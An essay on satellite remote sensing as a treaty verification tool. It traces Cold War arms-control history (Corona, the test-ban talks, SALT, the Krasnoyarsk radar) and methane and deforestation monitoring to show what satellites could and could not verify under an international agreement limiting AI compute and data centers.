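# Remote sensing as verification: what arms control, deforestation and emissions monitoring show for agreements on AI

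## Remote sensing, verification and the limits an AI agreement might set

Remote sensing is the measurement of objects or areas from a distance, usually with instruments on satellites or aircraft that record the energy a surface reflects or gives off. Governments use it to check whether others keep the rules they have agreed to. The United States and the Soviet Union began photographing each other's missile bases from orbit in the 1960s, and from 1972 they relied on such photographs to check compliance with treaty limits on nuclear arms. Brazil has measured the clearing of the Amazon by satellite since 1988, and its environmental inspectors later began acting on the images. More recently, researchers and regulators have compared satellite measurements of greenhouse gases with the amounts that companies and countries report.

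Since 2023, researchers have proposed applying remote sensing to artificial intelligence as well. Some have drafted international agreements that would restrict the most capable AI systems, and the parties to any such agreement would need a way to check on each other. Developers train these systems in data centers full of specialized chips. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that the largest data centers have enough electrical capacity for a mid-sized city. Nearly all the power they use becomes heat, and much of the cooling equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. It is still unclear whether such images would be enough to police a treaty. The best evidence comes from fields where people have tried to verify compliance with remote sensing for decades.

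### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting observations. Verification means judging from those observations whether a party kept a rule, and enforcement means acting against a breach. People often use the words interchangeably. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a dispute over a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that shows how they differ.

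The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site. In spring 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. Taking the photographs was monitoring, and comparing the count with the permits was verification. Neither step removed any turbines, and much of the enforcement came from public pressure. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the surplus, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. Verification was unusually easy here because turbines stand in the open and the permitted number was public.

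Papers on AI agreements define verification differently. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as nations' ability to detect non-compliance, ideally with reliable warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines it more broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. That includes cases where a developer wants to prove good behavior, for instance by showing which safety tests it ran, and satellites can't help with that. Remote sensing fits the narrower definition, in which a party may be hiding non-compliance.

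This literature mostly omits what should happen after a violation is detected. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, end their analysis at detection. This is partly why the older regimes are useful, since they have a long record of detected breaches, some punished and others not.

### What the sensors record

NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?* divides instruments into passive and active. Passive instruments record energy from the Sun or from the Earth itself, while active instruments send out their own pulse and record what returns.

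Optical satellites passively collect reflected sunlight in the visible and near-infrared range, producing images that look like photographs. An analyst can use these images to count a data center's cooling units and electrical substations, but not the chips indoors. However, the Federation of American Scientists points out that images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can reveal how the builder has laid out the floor for rows of computer racks.

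Radar satellites send out their own signals, at wavelengths long enough to pass through cloud, but sharp images are hard to get from orbit. To distinguish details 10 meters across using a 5-centimeter wavelength, a satellite would need an antenna about 4,250 meters long, according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*. Engineers therefore combine the echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves to simulate a much longer one. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, compares this to walking along a slatted fence at night and shining a flashlight through each gap to piece together the scene behind it. Analysts can also compare two radar passes over the same place to find changes too slight for the eye to see, such as the disturbance that heavy vehicles leave on a road.

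Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces emit, so they need no sunlight. According to course slides from the University of Northern British Columbia (UNBC, 2022), thermal infrared passes through haze and smoke but not clouds, and its images are usually coarser because there is less energy to capture. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* lists a best resolution of 3.5 meters for the commercial satellite HotSat-1, whose instrument can detect temperature differences of 2 °C. At a data center, a warm roof or a hot row of chillers may indicate that the machines inside are running.

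Spectrometers that measure gases split reflected sunlight into many narrow wavelength bands. Methane and carbon dioxide each absorb particular wavelengths, so an analyst can infer the amount of gas from how much light is missing at those wavelengths.

| Sensor | Cloud | Night | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | blocks the view | no usable image | hides whatever is beneath it |
| Radar | little obstacle | no obstacle | reflects the pulse, so only the building's outer shape appears |
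| Thermal infrared | blocks the view | works | shows how warm the roof is, not what warms it |
| Gas-measuring spectrometer | blocks the view | no measurement | gas appears only once it has escaped outdoors |

Spatial resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit time is the interval before a satellite can observe the same place again. There is a trade-off between them, because an instrument that records finer detail covers a narrower strip and takes longer to return. NASA gives the example of MODIS, which has pixels of 250 meters to 1 kilometer and returns every day or two, and the sharper Landsat 8, which takes 16 days. Clouds lengthen these intervals. If they cover a site half the time, a satellite with a 16-day revisit time gets a clear view about once every 32 days on average. Large commercial fleets have eased the trade-off. Korda writes that some providers now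 image the whole globe daily at 50 centimeters, while others reach 25 centimeters or better. For many users, price is then the tighter constraint, since a recent sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Minimum detectable size is the smallest clearing, leak or facility that a monitoring system reliably finds. It depends on much more than pixel size. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, predict that the satellite Tanager-1 can detect methane sources down to about 64 to 126 kilograms an hour, given a specified ground brightness, a specified Sun height and a light wind. The minimum also depends on how reliable detection must be. The company GHGSat reports that its satellites have a 50% chance of detecting a leak of 120 kilograms an hour. A minimum is hard to use in a treaty if it is quoted without its conditions and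 detection rate.

### Searching for a few hidden sites

Checking a declared site means looking at a known place, but finding an undeclared one requires a search, and simple arithmetic shows how searches for rare things go wrong.

The United States had 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, by the estimate in EIA's *Commercial buildings have gotten larger in the United States* (2020), a publication of the federal Energy Information Administration. Suppose that five of them secretly house AI chips. Suppose also that an automated detector scans images of every building, with a hit rate of 95% (it flags 95 of every 100 real sites) and a false-alarm rate of 1% (it flags one of every 100 ordinary buildings). The share of alarms that are real is then

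(hit rate × hidden sites) ÷ (hit rate × hidden sites + false-alarm rate × ordinary buildings).

The detector flags four or five of the hidden sites, but it also wrongly flags about 59,000 other buildings, so roughly one alarm in 12,400 is correct. If each alarm took an hour to check, about 30 analysts would need a year to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below one in a million.

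A false-positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. Small computing sites use ordinary cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite survey figures indicating that 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers. A detector that relied on chillers alone would flag about 177,000 buildings. False positives are also a problem when nobody is hiding what is being mapped. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a satellite map of the world's solar and wind installations, needed an extra model to filter them out.

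A second source of evidence can reduce false alarms. Suppose investigators also have electricity records, and a test for heavy, constant consumption catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. If the two tests err for unrelated reasons, both will flag only about 590 ordinary buildings, which inspectors could plausibly investigate. But investigating only the buildings that both tests flag raises the risk of missing a hidden site. Each hidden site now has an 85.5% chance of being flagged by both tests, and the chance that all five are is only 46%.

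Combining the two tests cuts the false leads to 590 only if their errors are unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten call visual detection and power monitoring independent, but their own examples suggest otherwise. Supermarkets have chillers on the outside and run refrigeration around the clock, so both methods could wrongly flag them. If the second test also flags a fifth of the buildings that the first wrongly flags, 11,800 false leads remain. A better second source is one that would not also flag a cold-storage warehouse, such as a customs record of chip shipments or the word of an employee.

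### What an AI agreement might limit

An agreement could cap the computation used in a single training run, the process in which a developer fits a model to data. This computation is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could also cap a site's capacity, in operations per second or number of chips, or require parties to declare every site above a certain size and treat any undeclared one as a breach. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or computing capacity above which such a rule applies. Published drafts disagree widely about where to set it, with strict limits on a training run ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

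All of these rules concern hardware, although people worry about what the software can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything to another party, and that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Computing hardware is physical, so an authority can count it or withhold it. The most capable models need a great deal of it, and about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes dangerous systems will keep needing large amounts of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the required amount to fall as algorithms improve, so a threshold would have to come down over time and cover ever smaller sites.

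Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it as the peak performance of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projected 1.4 million for the largest in 2026. As a rule of thumb, each H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt, so a site with 10,000 needs about 10 megawatts.

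The rule of thumb for inferring computing from power is already becoming less reliable. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 profile of a site in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers alone), or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each, because newer chips do more work per watt. A treaty would limit computation, but outside observers measure power and heat, and the same computation gives off less heat every year. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the IT figure, and sites typically run at 60 to 80% of capacity, so even a good estimate of a site's power gives only a rough estimate of its computing.

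The total computation used in a training run is harder still to judge from outside. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them, at 40% of peak, reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and one thousand reach it in under ten months. The building looks the same on a satellite image the day before the run crosses the limit as the day after, and it may also look the same if the chips are running models for customers instead of training them. Remote sensing can therefore help find undeclared sites and verify a cap on capacity, at least roughly, but verifying a cap on training requires evidence from inside the building.

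### Four questions for the older regimes

Whether remote sensing can detect a violation depends on the rule as much as on the sensor. Analysts can learn to recognize the shape of a missile silo or a cleared field, but a small data center looks like many other buildings.

A violator might hide a facility by building it underground or pumping its waste heat into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues mention. But concealment can also make sites easier to find. Korda recounts that China built inflatable domes over new missile silos, partly to block the view from above. In 2021, researchers including Korda used those distinctive domes to find three further fields with room for 320 silos.

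Action after detection may come too late to stop a training run. In Memphis, about three months passed between the aerial photographs and the new permit. A 29-day training run would have ended long before then. Its product is a file that the owner can copy, so it is much harder to take away than a surplus turbine.

In the early decades of arms control, two governments controlled the sensors and the data. More than 25 satellites can now monitor methane, according to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) in Washington. Government missions typically give their data to researchers, while private operators charge for access.

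## 1955 to 1972: satellites make arms limits checkable

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their armed forces and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He hoped this would reassure both sides against surprise attack. The proposal became known as Open Skies, and the Soviet leaders dismissed it the same day. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes their reaction as "100 percent negative". Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, objected that the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had, and that the plan would leave armaments as they were or even let them grow.

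Both objections had some force. Open Skies set no limit on weapons, so there was no commitment for the photographs to verify. Photographs that reassure in peacetime can also be used to choose targets in a war. Eisenhower partly conceded this when he told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that Zhukov must have badly wanted such pictures while fighting Germany.

### Photographs without permission

The United States then used high-flying U-2 aircraft to photograph Soviet territory without consent. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), this ended any chance of agreeing on a nuclear test ban at the Paris summit that month.

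Satellites replaced the aircraft within four months. Corona was the first American photographic satellite program. Twelve missions failed and a thirteenth carried no film, according to *CORONA*, a history by the NRO, the agency that runs US spy satellites. The next mission launched on 18 August 1960, and its film capsule came down a day later with pictures of 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. The capsule held more film than the whole U-2 program had produced until then. The first camera could distinguish details of 35 to 40 feet, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Corona*. That was far coarser than today's commercial satellites can achieve, but good enough to search for large construction sites.

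The photographs soon helped to correct a serious error. American politicians had been warning of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Papers later published by the State Department show that in early September 1961, US agencies' figures for the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the middle of that year ranged from "a few" to 125. The official estimate was 50 to 100. Later that month a new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, lowered the number to between 10 and 25. According to its conclusions, the change was based on "new information", much of which came from Corona.

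A limit on missiles would have meant little to the US government while its own agencies disagreed about how many the Soviet Union had. By the autumn of 1961, the Americans had a count they trusted, and they had made it without sending anyone into the country on the ground.

### Three inspections or seven

Satellites were much less help with a ban on nuclear tests. Monitors could detect explosions in the air and under water from a distance, but a deep underground explosion releases no radioactive debris and can be detected from far away only by the shaking it causes. Earthquakes also cause shaking, and *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the one test for telling them apart that experts accepted in 1958. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at all stations, whereas in an earthquake it should first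 move downward at some of them. In small events, background noise can hide that first movement.

Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The American estimates then rose sharply. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton test. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

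One source of error was the earthquake count, which the Americans had extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936. In 1962 they cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to 170. Another was the conversion from magnitude to explosive yield. In 1960 both governments proposed a threshold at magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons based on tests in Nevada. At the main Soviet test site, in different rock, the same magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons. Neither side knew that the threshold would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the United States.

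A country could also try to evade detection. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off inside a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. The theory held up, though experiments suggested a smaller reduction, but the method was hard to carry out. The United States planned to dig such a cavity for its own trial, and by 1965 it had spent more than $3.2 million without starting construction.

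The negotiators disagreed mainly over how many times a year each side could send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. The figures below come from Richards and Zavales's account and TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | US position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
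| July 1963 | none, with underground tests left out | none |

A misunderstanding made matters worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, after two informal conversations without an interpreter in late 1962, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.

The American number had some technical basis. In March 1963, witnesses told Congress that distant stations could firmly identify 20 of the 170 or so Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963). The stations would find some evidence that 75 more were earthquakes, and the last 75 would remain unidentified.

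If the Soviet Union had hidden one test a year among those 75 earthquakes and the Americans had chosen which events to inspect at random, seven inspections would have had a 9% chance of including the test, and three a 4% chance. For ten hidden tests, the chance of inspecting at least one would have been 60% with seven inspections and 32% with three. The real odds would have been better, since intelligence reports and geography could guide the choice, although inspectors in the right area might still have found nothing.

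Seven inspections were plainly better than three, but this arithmetic doesn't show how many are enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The bargaining supports his view. Burr and Montford report that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. The Soviet negotiators saw such flexibility as proof that the earlier demands had been arbitrary. One of them, Nikolai Fedorenko, argued in January 1963 that the old figure had no foundation because Washington had cut its quota in half, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

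It was also unclear what the two sides were counting. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained that the talks had not satisfactorily answered the question "the number of what?" The American delegate Charles Stelle gave his government's answer on 13 March 1963, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). To request an inspection in the Soviet Union, the Americans or the British would first submit readings from at least four seismic stations. They could then search an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometers with a team of 20 to 28, including about 14 of their own technical experts. The team could fly low over the area, dig and, after giving notice, drill. The host could exclude a sensitive defense installation, but the inspecting side could then cancel the visit without having it count against its quota.

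Few governments would welcome fourteen experts from a rival power on a flight over 500 square kilometers of their territory. Khrushchev had a particular reason to refuse. In a memoir passage that Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The American estimate of September 1961 suggests that Washington had already worked out much of this without inspectors.

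On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They signed the treaty on 5 August. Its five short articles do not mention verification, because the parties assumed their own distant sensors would be enough. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the following three decades, about one a week.

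By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. A complete ban probably would not have followed even if they had reached that point sooner. Uncertain seismology gave opponents of the ban their best argument, but they had others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even with an agreed number of inspections.

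### The three promises of 1972

When the two governments began negotiating limits on the weapons themselves in 1969, they looked for rules that each could check without entering the other's territory. On 26 May 1972, one day after the last Corona launch, they signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defenses against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), part of the package known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement make the same three promises in nearly the same words.

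In the first, each party undertakes to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to verify compliance. The articles neither define this phrase nor mention satellites, so neither government had to describe which systems it owned. Each party must use these means in a way consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". Satellites in orbit met that condition, but aircraft that crossed another country's airspace without permission, as the U-2 had done, did not.

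The second promise, the non-interference clause, bars each party from interfering with the other's lawfully operated technical means. Jamming, blinding or shooting down a satellite would break the agreement even if both parties kept to the missile limits.

The third forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification, but adds that neither party has to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could therefore continue to do so, but putting up a new roof to hide them would be a breach. The Americans saw this difficulty, and six days before the signing their delegation said it attached particular importance to the article's application to "fitting out or berthing submarines". The word "deliberate" raised another problem, because a photograph can show a cover over a silo but not the reason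 for it.

Questions about compliance went to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either party could raise a doubt and the other could voluntarily supply information. The commission had no inspectors and no power to punish. Its first serious disputes came within a few years. As a last resort, a party that believed the other was cheating could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its "supreme interests" were at stake.

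In 1972 Moscow accepted the observation from above that it had called espionage in 1955, partly because refusing would have kept very little secret. Satellites had been overhead for more than a decade and had already revealed most of the information Khrushchev had wanted to protect. The non-interference clause also protected the Soviet Union's own reconnaissance satellites. Neither agreement, however, provided for inspectors on the ground.

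### Counting launchers instead of warheads

The negotiators also had to limit things they could count in satellite photographs. They mainly limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and mostly did not limit the missiles inside. A silo takes many months to build and cannot move. Submarines are hidden at sea, but they spend long periods in shipyards and at their berths, which is why the Americans worried about roofs that could hide them there.

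The *Interim Agreement* barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The text gives no total for either side's silos, so each government had to rely on its own count of the other's. It limited the United States to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 tubes on 62. Neither side could increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15%, a limit meant to stop either from quietly fitting much larger missiles.

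The ABM Treaty followed the same approach. It allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 launchers in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. It also limited large radars, which are hard to hide and take years to build. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because one deep inside could help direct a nationwide defense. An analyst could check both conditions on a photograph. The treaty also capped interceptor missiles at 100 per area, but the cap covered only missiles "at launch sites", not those in a warehouse.

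The agreement did not cover some things that satellites could not reliably count. The United States had wanted to ban ICBM launchers that move by road or rail. It dropped the demand in the last week of negotiations and declared instead that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement also set no limit on spare missiles or warheads.

Leaving out warheads had the largest consequences. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The *Interim Agreement* expressly allowed the parties to modernize and replace their missiles. A submarine with 16 tubes counted as 16 launchers whether its missiles carried 16 warheads or 160, and a closed silo looks the same from orbit however many warheads its missile carries. The United States already had MIRVs in service when it signed,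 and the Soviet Union began deploying its own within a few years. Both countries added thousands of warheads while keeping their launchers within the limits.

Poor visibility was only part of the reason for the omission. The United States also led in MIRV technology and was reluctant to give up the advantage. But the verification problem was real. The American paper that accompanies the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still lists MIRV verification among the unresolved issues, three years after the launcher freeze.

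### Non-interference clauses in later treaties

The verification articles of 1972 became a model for later treaties between the same two powers. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue for an AI inspectorate and examine an Uppsala University database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They count ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

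These seventeen cases are not independent. The four agreements that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name as examples are all between Washington and Moscow, so the pattern may largely reflect one unusual relationship. The count also omits at least two multilateral treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, forbids both interference and concealment, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids interference. Even so, such clauses offer less to a large group of states than to two rivals. In 1972 each side gave up the right to hide and gained protection for its own satellites. Most members of a hundred-country treaty would have had no satellites to protect and would only have been promising not to hide. The 1963 test ban, which more than a hundred countries joined, depended on national technical means but contained no clause to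 protect them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that a non-interference clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be novel. The 1990 European treaty is a precedent for such a clause, but an AI agreement would need different wording. The 1972 promises of non-interference cover sensors that belong to a party to the treaty, while much of the published imagery of AI data centers comes from commercial satellites.

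## 1972 to 1991: disputed compliance and the move to inspections

Under the ABM Treaty, any new early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed one near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, that met neither requirement. The Soviet government took six years to admit the breach. The United States made other accusations in the same period on weaker evidence. Both governments came to accept that satellite monitoring had to be supplemented by inspections on the ground.

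### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The station had two buildings, each about ten stories high. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* puts the northeastern border, toward which its antenna pointed, almost 3,000 miles away. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was more than 450 miles away in another direction, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press clipping in the CIA's archive.

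An inland radar can track warheads toward their targets and guide interceptors. The rule therefore gave early warning, because a country that started building such a radar would reveal years in advance that it planned a nationwide defense.

US analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had been building the radar for several years before the satellite found it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Neither government had to announce where it was building radars, so the Americans had to search the Siberian forest for a ten-story structure.

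Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. An agreed statement attached to the treaty exempted radars with that purpose, so the Soviet defense depended on the radar's intended use, which a photograph cannot show. But its design was essentially identical to that of stations the Soviet Union acknowledged were for missile warning, and it closed the last gap in their coverage, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. Soviet officials responded with their own accusations, including one about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

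Katayev (1986), an arms control adviser to the Soviet leadership, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country.

The radar's military importance was less clear. Twenty US senators argued that the inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning time, and that this made sense only if the radar was meant to direct a defense. CIA analysts disagreed among themselves about how well it could do that, according to the press clipping *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists had dismissed it as "a single enormous and vulnerable radar of disputable purpose".

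The evidence became public in 1987. In April *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a Swedish company's satellite photograph of the site. Soviet officials let a group of US congressmen walk through the site in September and announced a halt to construction in October.

The Reagan administration still did not know how to respond to the radar. Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, which Reagan received in July 1988, came with a staff paper on whether to declare the radar a "material breach". In international law, such a declaration gives notice that the injured party may suspend some or all of the treaty. But no agency had proposed suspending any part of it, and the administration had no other response it wanted to make. Some advisers feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Both options in the paper did include one sanction,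 a refusal to sign any new treaty on strategic or space weapons until Moscow resolved the matter.

Soviet officials tried to resolve the dispute without admitting a violation. They offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, and later offered to turn it into an international center for space research. The United States insisted on demolition. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet government agreed to tear it down.

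Detection had some effect. US analysts had expected the radar to start working in 1987, but it never did. It is hard to say how much of this was due to American pressure. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted a new arms treaty, and Shevardnadze presented the admission as an example of a foreign policy that corrected its mistakes. The slow pace was tolerable because the radar was of no use to the Soviet Union until it was finished.

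### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The dispute was about the size of the explosions, not whether they had taken place, and the best evidence of their size came from seismometers thousands of kilometers away.

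The conversion from magnitude to yield, which had already distorted the threshold proposed in 1960, was again the problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that analysts had fitted the conversion to American and French tests, so it suited the Nevada test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly, so the conversion overestimates the yield of explosions there.

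In 1977 the Carter administration began to correct yield estimates for this geological difference, which lowered the estimates for tests that had looked like 300 kilotons to the legal limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* described the correction as a way to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, and noted that within a year new tests again appeared to be about double the limit. But Defense Department research had found the difference in the early 1970s, before the correction was politically convenient. Seismologists who rejected the charge of cheating argued that the 1977 correction was too small.

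Even with the right correction, yield measurements scatter. The Office of Technology Assessment expresses this scatter as a factor of uncertainty. Dividing the measured yield by the factor gives the low end of a range, and multiplying by it gives the high end. The range should contain the true yield 95 times in 100.

| Method | Factor | 95% range for a test measured at 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
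| Seismic methods in official use | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Newer seismic methods combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or a cable beside the bomb | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

A Defense Department official told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. The 95% is actually the chance that the true yield lies between 75 and 300 kilotons, so the statement made it sound easier than it was for the Soviet Union to test at twice the 150-kiloton limit. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure 150 or less is under one in 40. The chance that two such explosions would both measure that low is about one in 1,600, and for three it is about one in 64,000.

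Those odds hold only if the errors vary randomly from test to test. A systematic error affects every test in the same way, and a country could exploit it if it knew that its rival was underestimating its yields. Monitors can correct for this by calibration, measuring a few explosions directly at the site and adjusting the conversion.

About ten of the more than 200 Soviet explosions after 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, though the count varied with the method of estimation. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above it. Countries that often test close to the limit should produce such results, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintended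 breaches a year, and van der Vink and Paine report that this provision was known as the "whoops" clause.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Two years later Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed protocols that provided for on-site measurement, and both countries ratified the treaty, sixteen years after it was signed.

### How much cheating verification must catch

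Some critics of these treaties wanted monitors to catch any breach. In 1979, when Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended a new missile treaty, SALT II, before the Senate, he said monitors needed to catch only cheating large enough to affect the military balance, early enough for the United States to respond. Officials called this "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration promised "effective" verification instead, but in 1988 its adviser Paul Nitze defined that term in much the same way.

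Brown's standard requires detecting a breach, deciding on a response and carrying it out before the violator can benefit. Verification failed at Krasnoyarsk by the strict standard, because construction went unnoticed for years, but it probably succeeded by Brown's. The satellite found the radar about four years before it was due to operate, and a nationwide defense would also have needed many more interceptors than the treaty allowed. A few nuclear tests slightly above 150 kilotons would have been violations but would not have changed the balance.

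Technical experts can't choose between these standards. The Office of Technology Assessment compares the problem to keeping two rivals on opposite banks of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop someone from crossing depends on how deep the water is and what is on the other side. Verification determines how thin the ice is, and the depth of the water represents the consequences of getting caught cheating.

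The strategist Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection* (1961) that the risk of detection alone will not stop a government willing to cheat, because it will also consider how its victim would respond. In simplified form, cheating is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the harm the response would do to the cheater. If that harm is close to zero, even perfect sensors deter nobody. Iklé doubted that democracies would respond firmly, since rearming is expensive and any ambiguity in the evidence gives them a reason to wait.

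His RAND study of the previous year, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considers four kinds of response: condemnation by world opinion, political retaliation by the injured country, military steps that restore the position it would have had without the agreement, and military steps that go beyond that. Over Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union put up with condemnation for years. The staff paper of 1988 shows that Washington was not considering a military response. That left political retaliation, which put pressure on the Soviet Union because Gorbachev wanted the treaty that the Americans were threatening to withhold.

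### Treaty rules for things satellites could not see

SALT II, signed in June 1979, went further than the 1972 launcher freeze by restricting missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. The US Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would observe its limits, and the United States did so until 1986. Its negotiators found three ways to compensate for what satellite photographs could not show.

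The two sides dealt with multiple warheads through counting rules. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. The same principle applied to launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for a multiple-warhead missile looked like nearby silos for a single-warhead one, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The rule overstated the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but both sides could apply it using photographs.

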